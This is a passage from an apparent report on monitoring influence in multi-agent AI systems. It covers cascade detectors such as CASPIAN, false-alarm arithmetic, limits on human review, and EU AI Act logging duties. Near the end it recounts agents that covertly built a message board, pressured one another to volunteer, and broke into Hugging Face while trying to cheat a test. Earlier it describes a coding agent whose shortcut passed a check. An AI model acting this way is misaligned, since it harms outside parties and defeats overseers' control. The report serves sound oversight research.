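A useful early warning needs enough lead time for the overseer to respond before the harm occurs. Suppose an alarm about the Northgate note reaches the manager at 10:00, and she needs ten minutes to read the logs. If the approval agent places the order at 10:04, the alarm was correct but came too late to help her. False alarms also have to be rare enough that people keep investigating when an alarm goes off.

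### How CASPIAN raises an alarm

CASPIAN, which Venkatesh and colleagues published in May 2026, watches for attacks that spread from agent to agent. After every turn, it goes through four steps:

1. It turns the log into events, each with a sender, a receiver and one of four channels: messages, shared memory, tool outputs, and execution data such as delays and errors.
2. For each pair of agents and each channel, it calculates a form of transfer entropy from the sender to the receiver.
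3. It combines the channels into one table, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, and scales the entries so that busy agents don't dominate.
4. It calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂.

A table's singular values measure how strongly patterns of activity pass from senders to receivers. λ₁ measures the effect of the combination of senders with the largest joint effect on the receivers, and λ₂ measures that of the strongest combination independent of the first. Suppose agent A influences only B, with strength 1.0, and agent C influences only D, with strength 0.3. λ₁ is 1.0 and λ₂ is 0.3 without the scaling in step 3.

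The alert comes on when λ₁ and the total λ₁ + λ₂ both grow while the gap between the two strengths, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, narrows. If the strengths rise to 1.3 and 0.7 on the next turn, the gap is about 0.46, so the alert comes on if the gap was wider than that on the previous turn.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| λ₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.0 (1.54 times as much) |
| Ratio λ₂/λ₁ | 0.30 | 0.54 |
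| Gap | 0.70 | 0.46 |

All three conditions hold, so the alert is on. (The first is redundant, because λ₂ must have grown if λ₁ grew and the gap narrowed.) Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a narrowing gap as a sign that separate routes of influence are becoming coupled, which lets influence reinforce itself instead of dying out. But in this example A and B have no contact with C and D, so two unconnected pairs of agents that happen to get busier at the same time can apparently set off the alert.

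CASPIAN therefore looks for confirmation before it declares a cascade. It declares one immediately if the table contains a strong enough path and there is either a "phase shift" or influence spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits a few turns (three in this example) and checks whether the alert was on for at least half of them.

As printed, the phase-shift test can't fail once the alert is on. If R is the ratio λ₂/λ₁, the test is

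|R now − R before| / R before > R now − R before

The right side is the amount by which the gap has narrowed. Because R before is less than 1, dividing by it makes the left side larger than the right whenever R changes. In the example, the test compares 0.79 with 0.24. The alert already requires R to rise, so the phase-shift test adds nothing. Neither does the test for several channels, which is only an alternative to the phase shift. The appendix repeats the rule and gives no other definition.

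The path test has a similar flaw. It requires the weakest link of the best path to be at least as strong as a weighted average of all links. This condition is always met, because a single link counts as a path and the strongest link can't be weaker than an average. The scaling is also a problem. The printed formula seems to divide each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column totals. In a table scaled this way, λ₁ is always 1, apart from a tiny correction, so it can hardly grow.

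The program behind the published results probably works differently from the printed rules. Venkatesh and colleagues report that λ₁ alone separates attacks from normal runs fairly well, and that dropping the path test changes the results. Neither would be possible under those rules, so an operator would have to check the code before relying on the method.

### How well it detects attacks

The researchers tested CASPIAN on 2,908 runs in four software frameworks for multi-agent systems. Nearly a quarter of the runs contained no attack. The table compares CASPIAN with other methods in one of the frameworks, AutoGen.

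| Method | Attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | Attacks caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |
| Model that reads the whole run afterwards | 71% | not applicable |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the message network | 65% | 52% |
| Model that reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for single messages | 28% | 20% |

Across all frameworks, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate when it monitored several channels, but 61% when it monitored only messages.

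However, the two columns describe different alarms. The first uses the highest score over a complete run, which is known only after the run ends. The second uses the live alarm, which could go off often in normal runs, but the researchers don't report how often it does. If λ₁ and λ₂ fluctuated at random, independently and by similar percentages, both would rise in a quarter of all turns, and λ₂ would rise by the larger percentage in half of those. The alert would then come on in one turn in eight, and at least once in 93% of 20-turn runs. Real runs won't follow this pattern exactly, but it shows how much the rate of false alarms depends on the confirmation rules.

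The lead time before the harm is also unknown, because the five turns are counted from the start of the attack. If one purchasing agent acts per turn, the team needs only five turns to get from the false claim about Northgate to the order.

Lead time is less of a problem for changes that take months. *Spectral signatures of gradual disempowerment*, a proposal from the research group Equilibria Network, would use related measures to track whether people are slowly losing influence to AI systems. It suggests monitoring whether people still connect the different parts of a network, whether AI agents reach agreement among themselves much faster than people do, and whether the network's main division is between people and AI. It acknowledges that a system could pass all three checks while AI agents manipulate people, because the measures ignore the content of messages.

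### Slow recovery before a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. It follows from the formula that De Marzo and colleagues used for conformity. With a conformity strength of 2, a group can get stuck on opinion B even though the model slightly prefers A. Suppose that preference, *h*, slowly grows, perhaps because a shared file collects more arguments for A. At about *h* = 0.27, the group switches to A. The table shows how much of a small disturbance remains at values of *h* below that point, if all agents choose again in every round.

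| Preference for A (*h*) | Left after one round | Left after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 36% |

An overseer can look for this without knowing the formula. When disturbances last longer, successive measurements of the group become more strongly correlated. Disturbances also accumulate, which makes the group's behaviour vary more. But these signs appear only if the group approaches the tipping point gradually, so they may be absent when a system accepts a cheat in a single turn.

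In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing down in simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in shared factories, could give one another resources or attack one another, and dropped out when their resources ran out. Some communities stayed large and others collapsed. In some runs, the researchers used instructions to suppress a particular value, such as benevolence, in half of the agents.

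The table gives two measures for each condition. The first is the difference, in number of agents, between the population at which a healthy community settles and the level below which it tends to collapse. The second is the correlation between the population's deviations from its average on consecutive simulated days.

| Suppressed value | Distance to the tipping point | Correlation between days |
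|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The correlation was higher in communities closer to their tipping point, as the theory predicts. But the researchers compared conditions after the runs had ended, and they used only communities that had not collapsed. They didn't test whether a rising correlation would have warned anyone about a particular community. Three of the four correlations are so close that an overseer would probably need a long record to tell them apart. And because the communities started with 3 to 33 agents, some of the correlation may come from gradual growth toward the usual size instead of slow recovery.

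*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slowing down can warn of collapse in honey bee colonies. In mathematical models, a colony could approach the kind of tipping point that produces slowing down, but detecting the signal took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the expected temperature trends did appear, but they did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a weak one.

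Agents are easier to measure than bees because an operator can log every action, but the third question remains open for them. An operator who tries this method should compare it with a simpler one, such as counting the agents that show the behaviour.

### A test that needs many runs

A group may also start to coordinate without coming near a tipping point. Riedl tested for this in the guessing game where ten agents' numbers have to add up to a hidden total. The experiment had 600 groups running on GPT-4.1, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. The first set only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added advice to think about what the other agents might do.

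Riedl's first test applies the measure Ψ to the group's total error. The second takes two agents at a time and measures how much information about their next guesses is available only from both of their current guesses together. Both scores can be above zero by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl shuffled the order of the rounds many times and checked whether the real score was higher than nearly all the scores from the shuffled rounds.

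The first test flagged only 3.5% of the groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl found strong evidence of coordination only by combining the results of all groups. The second test flagged 32% of the groups, but its rate was lowest (18%) among groups whose agents had been advised to think about the other agents. Agents in those groups best combined different roles with a shared aim. An alarm based on the second test would therefore have gone off least often where useful coordination was strongest.

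Given hundreds of runs, the tests can help an operator learn whether a type of system tends to coordinate. They are much less suited to showing that coordination has begun in one run.

### Predicting a cascade before it starts

An overseer has the most time to respond if she can predict a cascade before the system runs. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) predicts cascades among agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent sees the post and how many of the accounts it follows have already shared it. The researchers estimated the probability of sharing, *f*(*m*, *k*), by asking a single agent to decide 200 times for each combination of *m* sharers among *k* followed accounts.

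An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares the post. By the time *m* contacts have shared it, the chance that the agent has shared it too is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If the probabilities for one, two and three sharers are 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent has about a 50% chance of having shared after the third (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The researchers put these chances into a standard theory of how cascades spread through networks and compared the predictions with simulations of 1,000 agents in which the language model made every decision. The predictions were close, including for the number of initial sharers needed to start a large cascade.

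They were close only because the measurements included the number of contacts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Someone who measured only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post would treat these cases as the same.

Baumann and Starnini measured this error by averaging the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the predicted cascade size was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The error disappeared when every agent had the same number of contacts. The averaged response usually predicted too much spread, but for a post about gun rights in a sparse network it predicted far too little and missed a large cascade. Because the error can go in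 either direction, an overseer can't fix it with a standard correction.

Measurement errors matter most near a tipping point. If each additional sharer leads to *G* further sharers on average, a small error in the measured response grows by a factor of

1 + *G* + *G*² + *G*³ + … = 1/(1 − *G*)

This factor is 2 when *G* is 0.5 and 20 when *G* is 0.95. Predictions are therefore least reliable for systems close to tipping, which is where an overseer most needs them.

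The measurements took about two million queries per post. An operator with less money could start with the hubs, whose responses matter most in an uneven network. The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts. Its agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Agents that work together on software read one another's arguments and remember earlier exchanges, so an operator would have to measure their responses to many more kinds of input.

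### One cascade in 10,000 runs

As with the probes for collusion, most alarms are false if cascades are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cascades, gives a false alarm in 1% of normal runs, and one run in 10,000 contains a cascade. In a million runs, this gives:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a cascade | 100 | 90 |
| Without a cascade | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

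Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those 90 cascades takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 19 hours per cascade. At the detection rate CASPIAN reached in AutoGen and its 5% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 580 would be real.

Even a detector that caught every cascade would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 normal runs. The tests of CASPIAN included fewer than 700 runs without an attack, too few to measure such a low rate.

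A second test is a more practical solution. If another detector with the same error rates checks every alarm, it passes on 81 real cascades and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the two detectors err independently, but two measures based on the same table of influence would often be wrong together. A better second test might be a model that reads the messages, or a replay with the suspicious message removed.

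### What to do about a weak signal

With these numbers, an operator makes about 112 responses for every cascade the detector catches. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a cascade is more than 112 times the burden of one response. The first response should therefore impose little burden and be easy to reverse.

Slowing the agents down is often the least disruptive option. The operator can let them keep reading and planning but hold back actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. In the purchasing team, this would mean delaying the order for brake cables by an hour while someone checks the notes. The delay also increases the lead time, so an alarm that would otherwise come too late can still be useful. But the agents can still influence one another during the delay, and waiting may do too much harm when they are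 responding to an emergency.

Isolating an agent stops its influence more directly, but the operator has to choose the right one. When CASPIAN detected a successful attack, it correctly named the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of test attacks. It correctly named all three of the source, the main amplifier and the main go-between in only 33% to 51% of cases. An operator who relied on it to isolate the source would therefore sometimes stop the wrong agent and leave the real source running. Isolation may also come too late if the pattern has already reached other agents' memory files.

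The operator can also have people review a sample of agents. If 3% of the agents in a system have picked up a bad habit, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer still has to recognise the habit, and a random sample will probably miss a few influential hubs, so it makes sense to add the best-connected agents to the sample. Reviewing runs without an alarm is a poor way to find missed cascades, because in this example only about one run in 100,000 contains one. Operators can learn more about what their detector misses by planting harmless test cascades.

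All of these responses can interrupt useful agreement. If one of 10,000 agents working on a proof finds the key step and the others adopt it, influence grows quickly and spreads through several channels, much as it would in an attack. In Riedl's experiment, neither alignment among the agents nor complementary roles predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. An operator who broke up every group that started to act together would lose some of that benefit.

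An operator can measure how much the response disrupts the work by triggering it at random in some runs that raised no alarm and comparing their results with those of undisturbed runs. If an hour's delay hardly affects the results, the operator can respond even to weak signals. If isolating one agent often ruins the work, it makes sense to wait for a second test.

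## What people can take in, and who must show it to them

Even with perfect logs, the time overseers have for reading limits how much influence between agents they can see. As a system grows, an operator can buy more computing power to run detectors, but people don't read any faster. Delaying an order by an hour helps only if someone uses the hour to look at what the agents wrote.

### A day's reading

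Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before giving a wrong answer. The log was 7,230 words long, about 80 words per message, and a person would need half an hour to read it at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. At that pace, a person reading for eight hours without a break would get through 1,440 messages.

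If the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged about the Navier–Stokes problem were as long as reports of a web search, one person would need 1,875 working days, or about eight years, to read them. About 170 people would have had to read at the same time, day and night, to keep up during the 88 hours the agents took to find the proof. Each would have seen less than 1% of the messages, so different people would usually have read the successive steps by which a claim spread. Reading them would probably take even longer, because mathematical arguments are slower to read.

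Finding an error also takes more than reading. Epperson and colleagues gave six people with computing backgrounds 15 minutes to find the errors in a failed run. These participants read for about ten minutes before they tried a change. Eight others got a list of the known errors and half an hour to steer a failed run to the right answer by editing messages. Only two succeeded, both by editing messages near the beginning of the run. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, partly because the agents' answers varied by chance.

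Companies nevertheless depend heavily on human judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. But 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. A person can follow ten steps, so the success of these arrangements is weak evidence that human evaluation would work for systems that run for thousands.

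### Reading less

A random sample of messages can give an overseer a fair picture of what agents write about, but a poor one of how they influence one another, because influence connects one message to another. An overseer who reads a random 1% of messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both a given claim and a given reply to it, and a one in a million chance of seeing all of a given chain of three. She would learn more about influence by picking a few final decisions at random and reading everything that led to each. This method depends on the log linking each decision to all its sources, which it can't do if agents used a channel that nobody recorded.

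A summary can cover all the messages, but it has to leave out most of the detail. To fit the Navier–Stokes messages into one day's reading, a summary could keep only one word for every 1,875, or about one word for every 23 messages, so whoever writes it decides almost everything the overseer sees.

Even the summary of a single agent's work can mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, one participant believed from the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. In the second, which compared three kinds of summary, participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that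 the agent had followed a reasonable process.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the display, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but only slightly more accurately (by 0.18). They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error (by 0.85). These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they are a reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes its users.

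Operators can also have agents pause and ask a person about certain actions, which is called escalation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that an escalation rule has to balance the burden of interrupting people against the risk of letting the agent continue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that each escalation tires the reviewer, who becomes more likely to approve the next one without thinking.

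Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a program sends the most suspicious ones to a reviewer. These invented numbers show how a stricter rule can make the system less safe:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Share of those the reviewer recognises | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |
| 200 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

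*Oversight Has a Capacity* finds the same pattern, with safety highest when only some cases are escalated. However, its reviewers are mathematical models, so the best escalation rate for real people is unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also favours concentrating review on selected cases, but its author hasn't measured reviewers' time or the defects they miss, and calls the benefit a design claim.

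A system's accuracy doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. The second system presumably gave better signs of when it was wrong.

A rule applied to one action at a time can also miss harmful influence. Each step in the purchasing team looked ordinary, so none would have prompted an escalation. A better rule for that team would escalate an order when several favourable judgements come from one source.

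### Assistants that read the traces

An operator can have another AI system do the reading and report to a person. *MUSE* (2026) tests such an assistant for people who supervise data-analysis agents. Participants who used it took 17 minutes per task on average, 35% less time than those who got no explicit warnings about possible mistakes. But they were only 9% faster than participants who got warnings from the same detector without the assistant, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The warnings may therefore account for most of the time saved.

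An assistant that reads agents' messages is exposed to the same influence as the agents. If it reads in the notes file that Northgate supplies two large bicycle makers, it may accept the claim for the same reason the capacity agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about monitoring agents in general and adds that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. An operator can reduce the risk by having the assistant check claims against outside records, such as a company register, instead of judging whether they sound plausible.

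The assistant also influences the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites anchoring research that found people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Overseers could guard against this by recording their own judgement before opening the assistant's report. This takes time, so they could do it for only a fraction of cases, but it would show how often they change their minds to match the assistant.

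### What studies of people have measured

People who build multi-agent systems disagree about what people should be able to see. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters at one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as design. Developers wanted to know what information each agent had when it made a decision, because errors could enter there. Several participants preferred to give ordinary users summaries and a clear statement of what the system can't do. Others wanted records for auditors.

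The catch-22 in the title came from a participant who said that businesses need transparency to trust these systems in the long run, but first want proof that the systems work. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to record what happened. The interviews can't show how common these views are, since all 13 people worked for one company and had chosen to build such systems early.

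Some displays help developers find more problems. *DiLLS* (2026) describes one that organises a log into plans, actions and individual operations, and marks where each succeeded or failed. Twelve people with experience of multi-agent systems each examined two failed runs for up to 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with an ordinary chronological log. They reported 3.67 failures on average with DiLLS and 2.25 without it. They were also more confident with DiLLS, at 4.50 on a five-point scale compared with 3.42.

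Participants agreed more when they used DiLLS. Of the failures found in a run, 58% were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% when they used the ordinary log. They may have understood the run better with DiLLS. They may also have followed the same marks on the screen, in which case they would have agreed even where the marks were wrong.

Pictures of the agents had less measurable effect. Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, designed avatars with props that indicate an agent's speciality, such as a magnifying glass for finding facts. They then gave 124 people four office tasks to do with a team of five agents, and analysed the answers of 121. Each person used one of four versions:

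- a short text that named the agents involved
- a longer text that also explained what they were for
- one merged picture beside the combined answer
- a separate avatar beside each agent's contribution.

The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the system explained itself, how much their trust changed, or how demanding they found the work. In interviews with 20 participants, those who had seen separate avatars were the clearest in describing several agents with different views. Many of those who had seen a short text or the merged picture thought they were dealing with a single agent.

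One participant trusted the system more because the separate perspectives agreed. Such displays can encourage too much trust in this way. Here, all the agents ran on the same small model and could easily make the same mistake. The avatars also showed only who had contributed to an answer. If one agent's error had shaped another's contribution, the display would have credited the second agent.

Researchers working with groups of robots faced the problem of scale earlier. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display of every robot with one that showed only the state of each group. The group display led to better performance and made operators with different abilities perform more alike. But those robots were largely interchangeable. In a team of language-model agents, one member may hold the only correct fact, and a display of the group's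 average state would hide it.

People can also miss errors when they have little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective. They often missed the silent defects and felt very confident. Many ran generic checks that would not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

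No study appears to have tested whether any display helps people find the true source of an influence faster or more accurately. Studies have measured reported failures, time, confidence and satisfaction, but none of these shows that someone named the right agent. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant a false claim in one agent's notes, rerun the system to confirm that the claim changed the decision, and compare how quickly and accurately people trace it using different displays.

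The nearest evidence from real work comes from *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which counts who corrected whom in three experiments run by one person and a team of agents. The person caught the errors behind 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrections, and the lead agent caught 18%, 25% and 22%. These figures leave out errors that participants noticed in their own work. The person was often most useful on problems that required scientific judgement, particularly when looking at charts that one of the agents had drawn.

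The person also made mistakes, such as saying the team had collected no data, which the lead agent corrected by checking the files. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. People and agents evidently corrected one another, but the count excludes errors nobody noticed, so it doesn't measure how many the person missed.

### Watching the coordination

Many approval screens show a finished result and ask someone to accept or reject it. The purchasing team's manager might see an order for 30,000 brake cables with green ticks for vetting, price and capacity. By then the false claim has already influenced the order, though she appears to be in control. Bohr calls such arrangements "governance illusions". They apply tools designed for human decisions to outcomes that emerge from coordination among machines.

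Bohr's alternative, coordination transparency (2026), has overseers observe and steer what passes between agents while it is happening. It has four components, which the purchasing team could use like this:

- Interaction logging records who wrote each sentence in the notes file and who opened it.
- Live coordination monitoring alerts the manager when two judgements depend on the same source.
- Intervention hooks let her hold the order, remove the note and run the later agents again.
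- Boundary conditions block any order whose price and capacity judgements lack separate sources.

With all four in place, the manager would have had a good chance of stopping the order. But someone had to decide in advance that shared sources matter. Otherwise, she would have watched five agents behaving normally in real time and had no reason to press the button. A display of interactions can therefore create an illusion of control too.

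In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively in a system only if they have knowledge of it and can observe and control it. They base this partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

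Someone reading a log can find an error that isn't visible in the result, but only if they know what the method should have been. Passi and Singh add that the relevant records are long and scattered across plans, tool calls and memory. Even with access to them, users often can't tell why one agent treated another's answer as authoritative. Agents' explanations of their own reasoning are an unreliable substitute for these records.

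The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to classify the leg movements of a walking fly. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he glanced at a simple chart to see whether the lines for the two sides rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. But the chart could still look right when every label was off by one frame, an error that could occur if an agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently.

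Overseers of multi-agent systems could use similar cues. For the purchasing team, a useful cue would be the number of separate sources behind the price and capacity judgements. The manager would see a 1 and know to ask questions without opening a log. Cues will be harder to find for agents working on unfamiliar problems. Biologists know how flies walk, but nobody knows as much about how a healthy group of 10,000 agents exchanges ideas.

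Writing rules in advance is similarly difficult. The biologists debated how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. An agent given few instructions had to make its own assumptions and did slightly worse in a small test, but if the biologists wrote detailed ones, they risked doing the important part of the task themselves. Bohr's boundary conditions have the same weakness, since an operator who could foresee every harmful interaction would hardly need to watch for them.

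Passi and Singh's fieldwork covers one laboratory, and its cases concern agents' methods rather than influence among agents. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of early adopters, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, the fieldwork supports a useful addition to Bohr's proposal. Operators should record and monitor interactions, but decide what to show based on what the overseer needs to notice, which may be very little of what the software can display.

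### Records that cross company boundaries

When agents belong to different companies, an overseer first needs to know whose agent sent a message. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction and can carry information such as who operates it.

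If Northgate's sales agent had an identifier, the bicycle manufacturer could store it with every message it received from the agent. After the failed order, an investigator with access to both companies' logs could use the identifier to match their records of the conversation. The identifier would not show why Northgate's agent quoted such a low price, or whether a third company's agent had influenced it. A dishonest operator could also register under a false name, unless the issuer of the identifiers verified who was registering.

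Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. They ask who is in a position to act on each risk, but don't recommend particular laws. They advise an organisation to work out which level of shared governance applies to its system, choose controls that work at that level, and then decide whether to deploy. The fewer of the agents an organisation controls, the more its logging depends on agreements with others or on public infrastructure.

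They also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of today's models that may not last. Communicating in readable messages is probably one of them. A contract that gives a company the right to see another company's logs would lose much of its value if agents stopped communicating in words.

Sharing logs can expose trade secrets and private information. The manufacturer's agent may have the highest price it is allowed to pay in its context window, which Northgate would want to know. Logs can also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. If an agent has a permanent identifier, anyone who collects enough of its records could build a profile of the person it works for. Chan and colleagues discuss this risk and the power that such records could give to whoever holds them.

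Some compromises reveal less. In one, each company keeps its own log and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it every hour. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different one. If something goes wrong, an independent auditor can read both logs, confirm that nobody has altered them, and report only what is relevant to the incident. The auditor would still depend on what each company chose to record, since a fingerprint can't show that a log was complete.

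Passi and Singh advise organisations to demand access to incident records, independent review and clear retention periods before they adopt an agent. A large customer may get these terms from the company that sells it agents, but it has less leverage over the companies its agents trade with, and the influence may have come from one of those companies.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains duties on both logging and human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary order for brake cables would not fall under them. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

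| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| Article 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it, including by overriding or stopping it. |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Developers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. |
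| Article 26 | Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. |

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable, none of the duties in the table applies yet in December 2026.

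Even when Articles 12 and 14 do apply, it will be uncertain how far they cover interactions among agents. Both concern a single system, and neither mentions messages between agents. If a company deploys five hiring agents as one system, Article 12 arguably covers what passes between them, because the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. If the agents count as separate systems with different owners, each may need its own log, but neither article requires anyone to combine the logs.

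Other parts of the Act come closer to covering how agents influence one another. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires developers to document how a system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. That document describes the design, so it can't show which agent influenced a particular decision. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with component suppliers on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide, while protecting trade secrets. An outside agent that only negotiates with the system is probably not a component, so Article 25 wouldn't require an agreement with its supplier.

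The Act also sets no limit on how many agents or decisions one person may oversee. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that agents already act faster than the people legally responsible for them can follow, and that the problem is acute when one person answers for many agents. Passi and Singh fear that such people will take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They want organisations to give overseers dedicated time and to state who can halt a process, revoke an agent's access or demand a rerun.

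## A real case: the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which agents broke into its systems while looking for ways to cheat on a test. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken part.

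OpenAI published a technical report on the case on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to study the agents' behaviour.

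### How the board drew agents in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents could install software from a shared repository, and a few noticed that they could also leave text there for others to find.

Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task couldn't be solved and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't seem to realise that its request had started the exchange. Its reasoning text described many agents discovering messaging at the same time, so an overseer who asked it how the board began would probably have got a wrong answer.

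About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI removed the rest of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began to organise the others. It divided the search for a general way to cheat into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

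Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] had long-running agents act as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to volunteer. One agent agreed and then tried to delay. A recruiter told it the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to keep its promise. The agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group, and seems to have gone ahead.

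The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 suggested that the company might hold useful information, and other agents took up the search. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way in, and another confirmed that it worked and posted the result. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were taking part when the confirmation appeared. The share then rose quickly to over 90%, although some agents may have joined only briefly.

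The coordinators changed along with the work. PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% on 11 July, when agents leading the attack became more active. One of them had made an important breakthrough that afternoon. A list of influential agents made on 9 July would therefore have missed some of the most important ones on 11 July.

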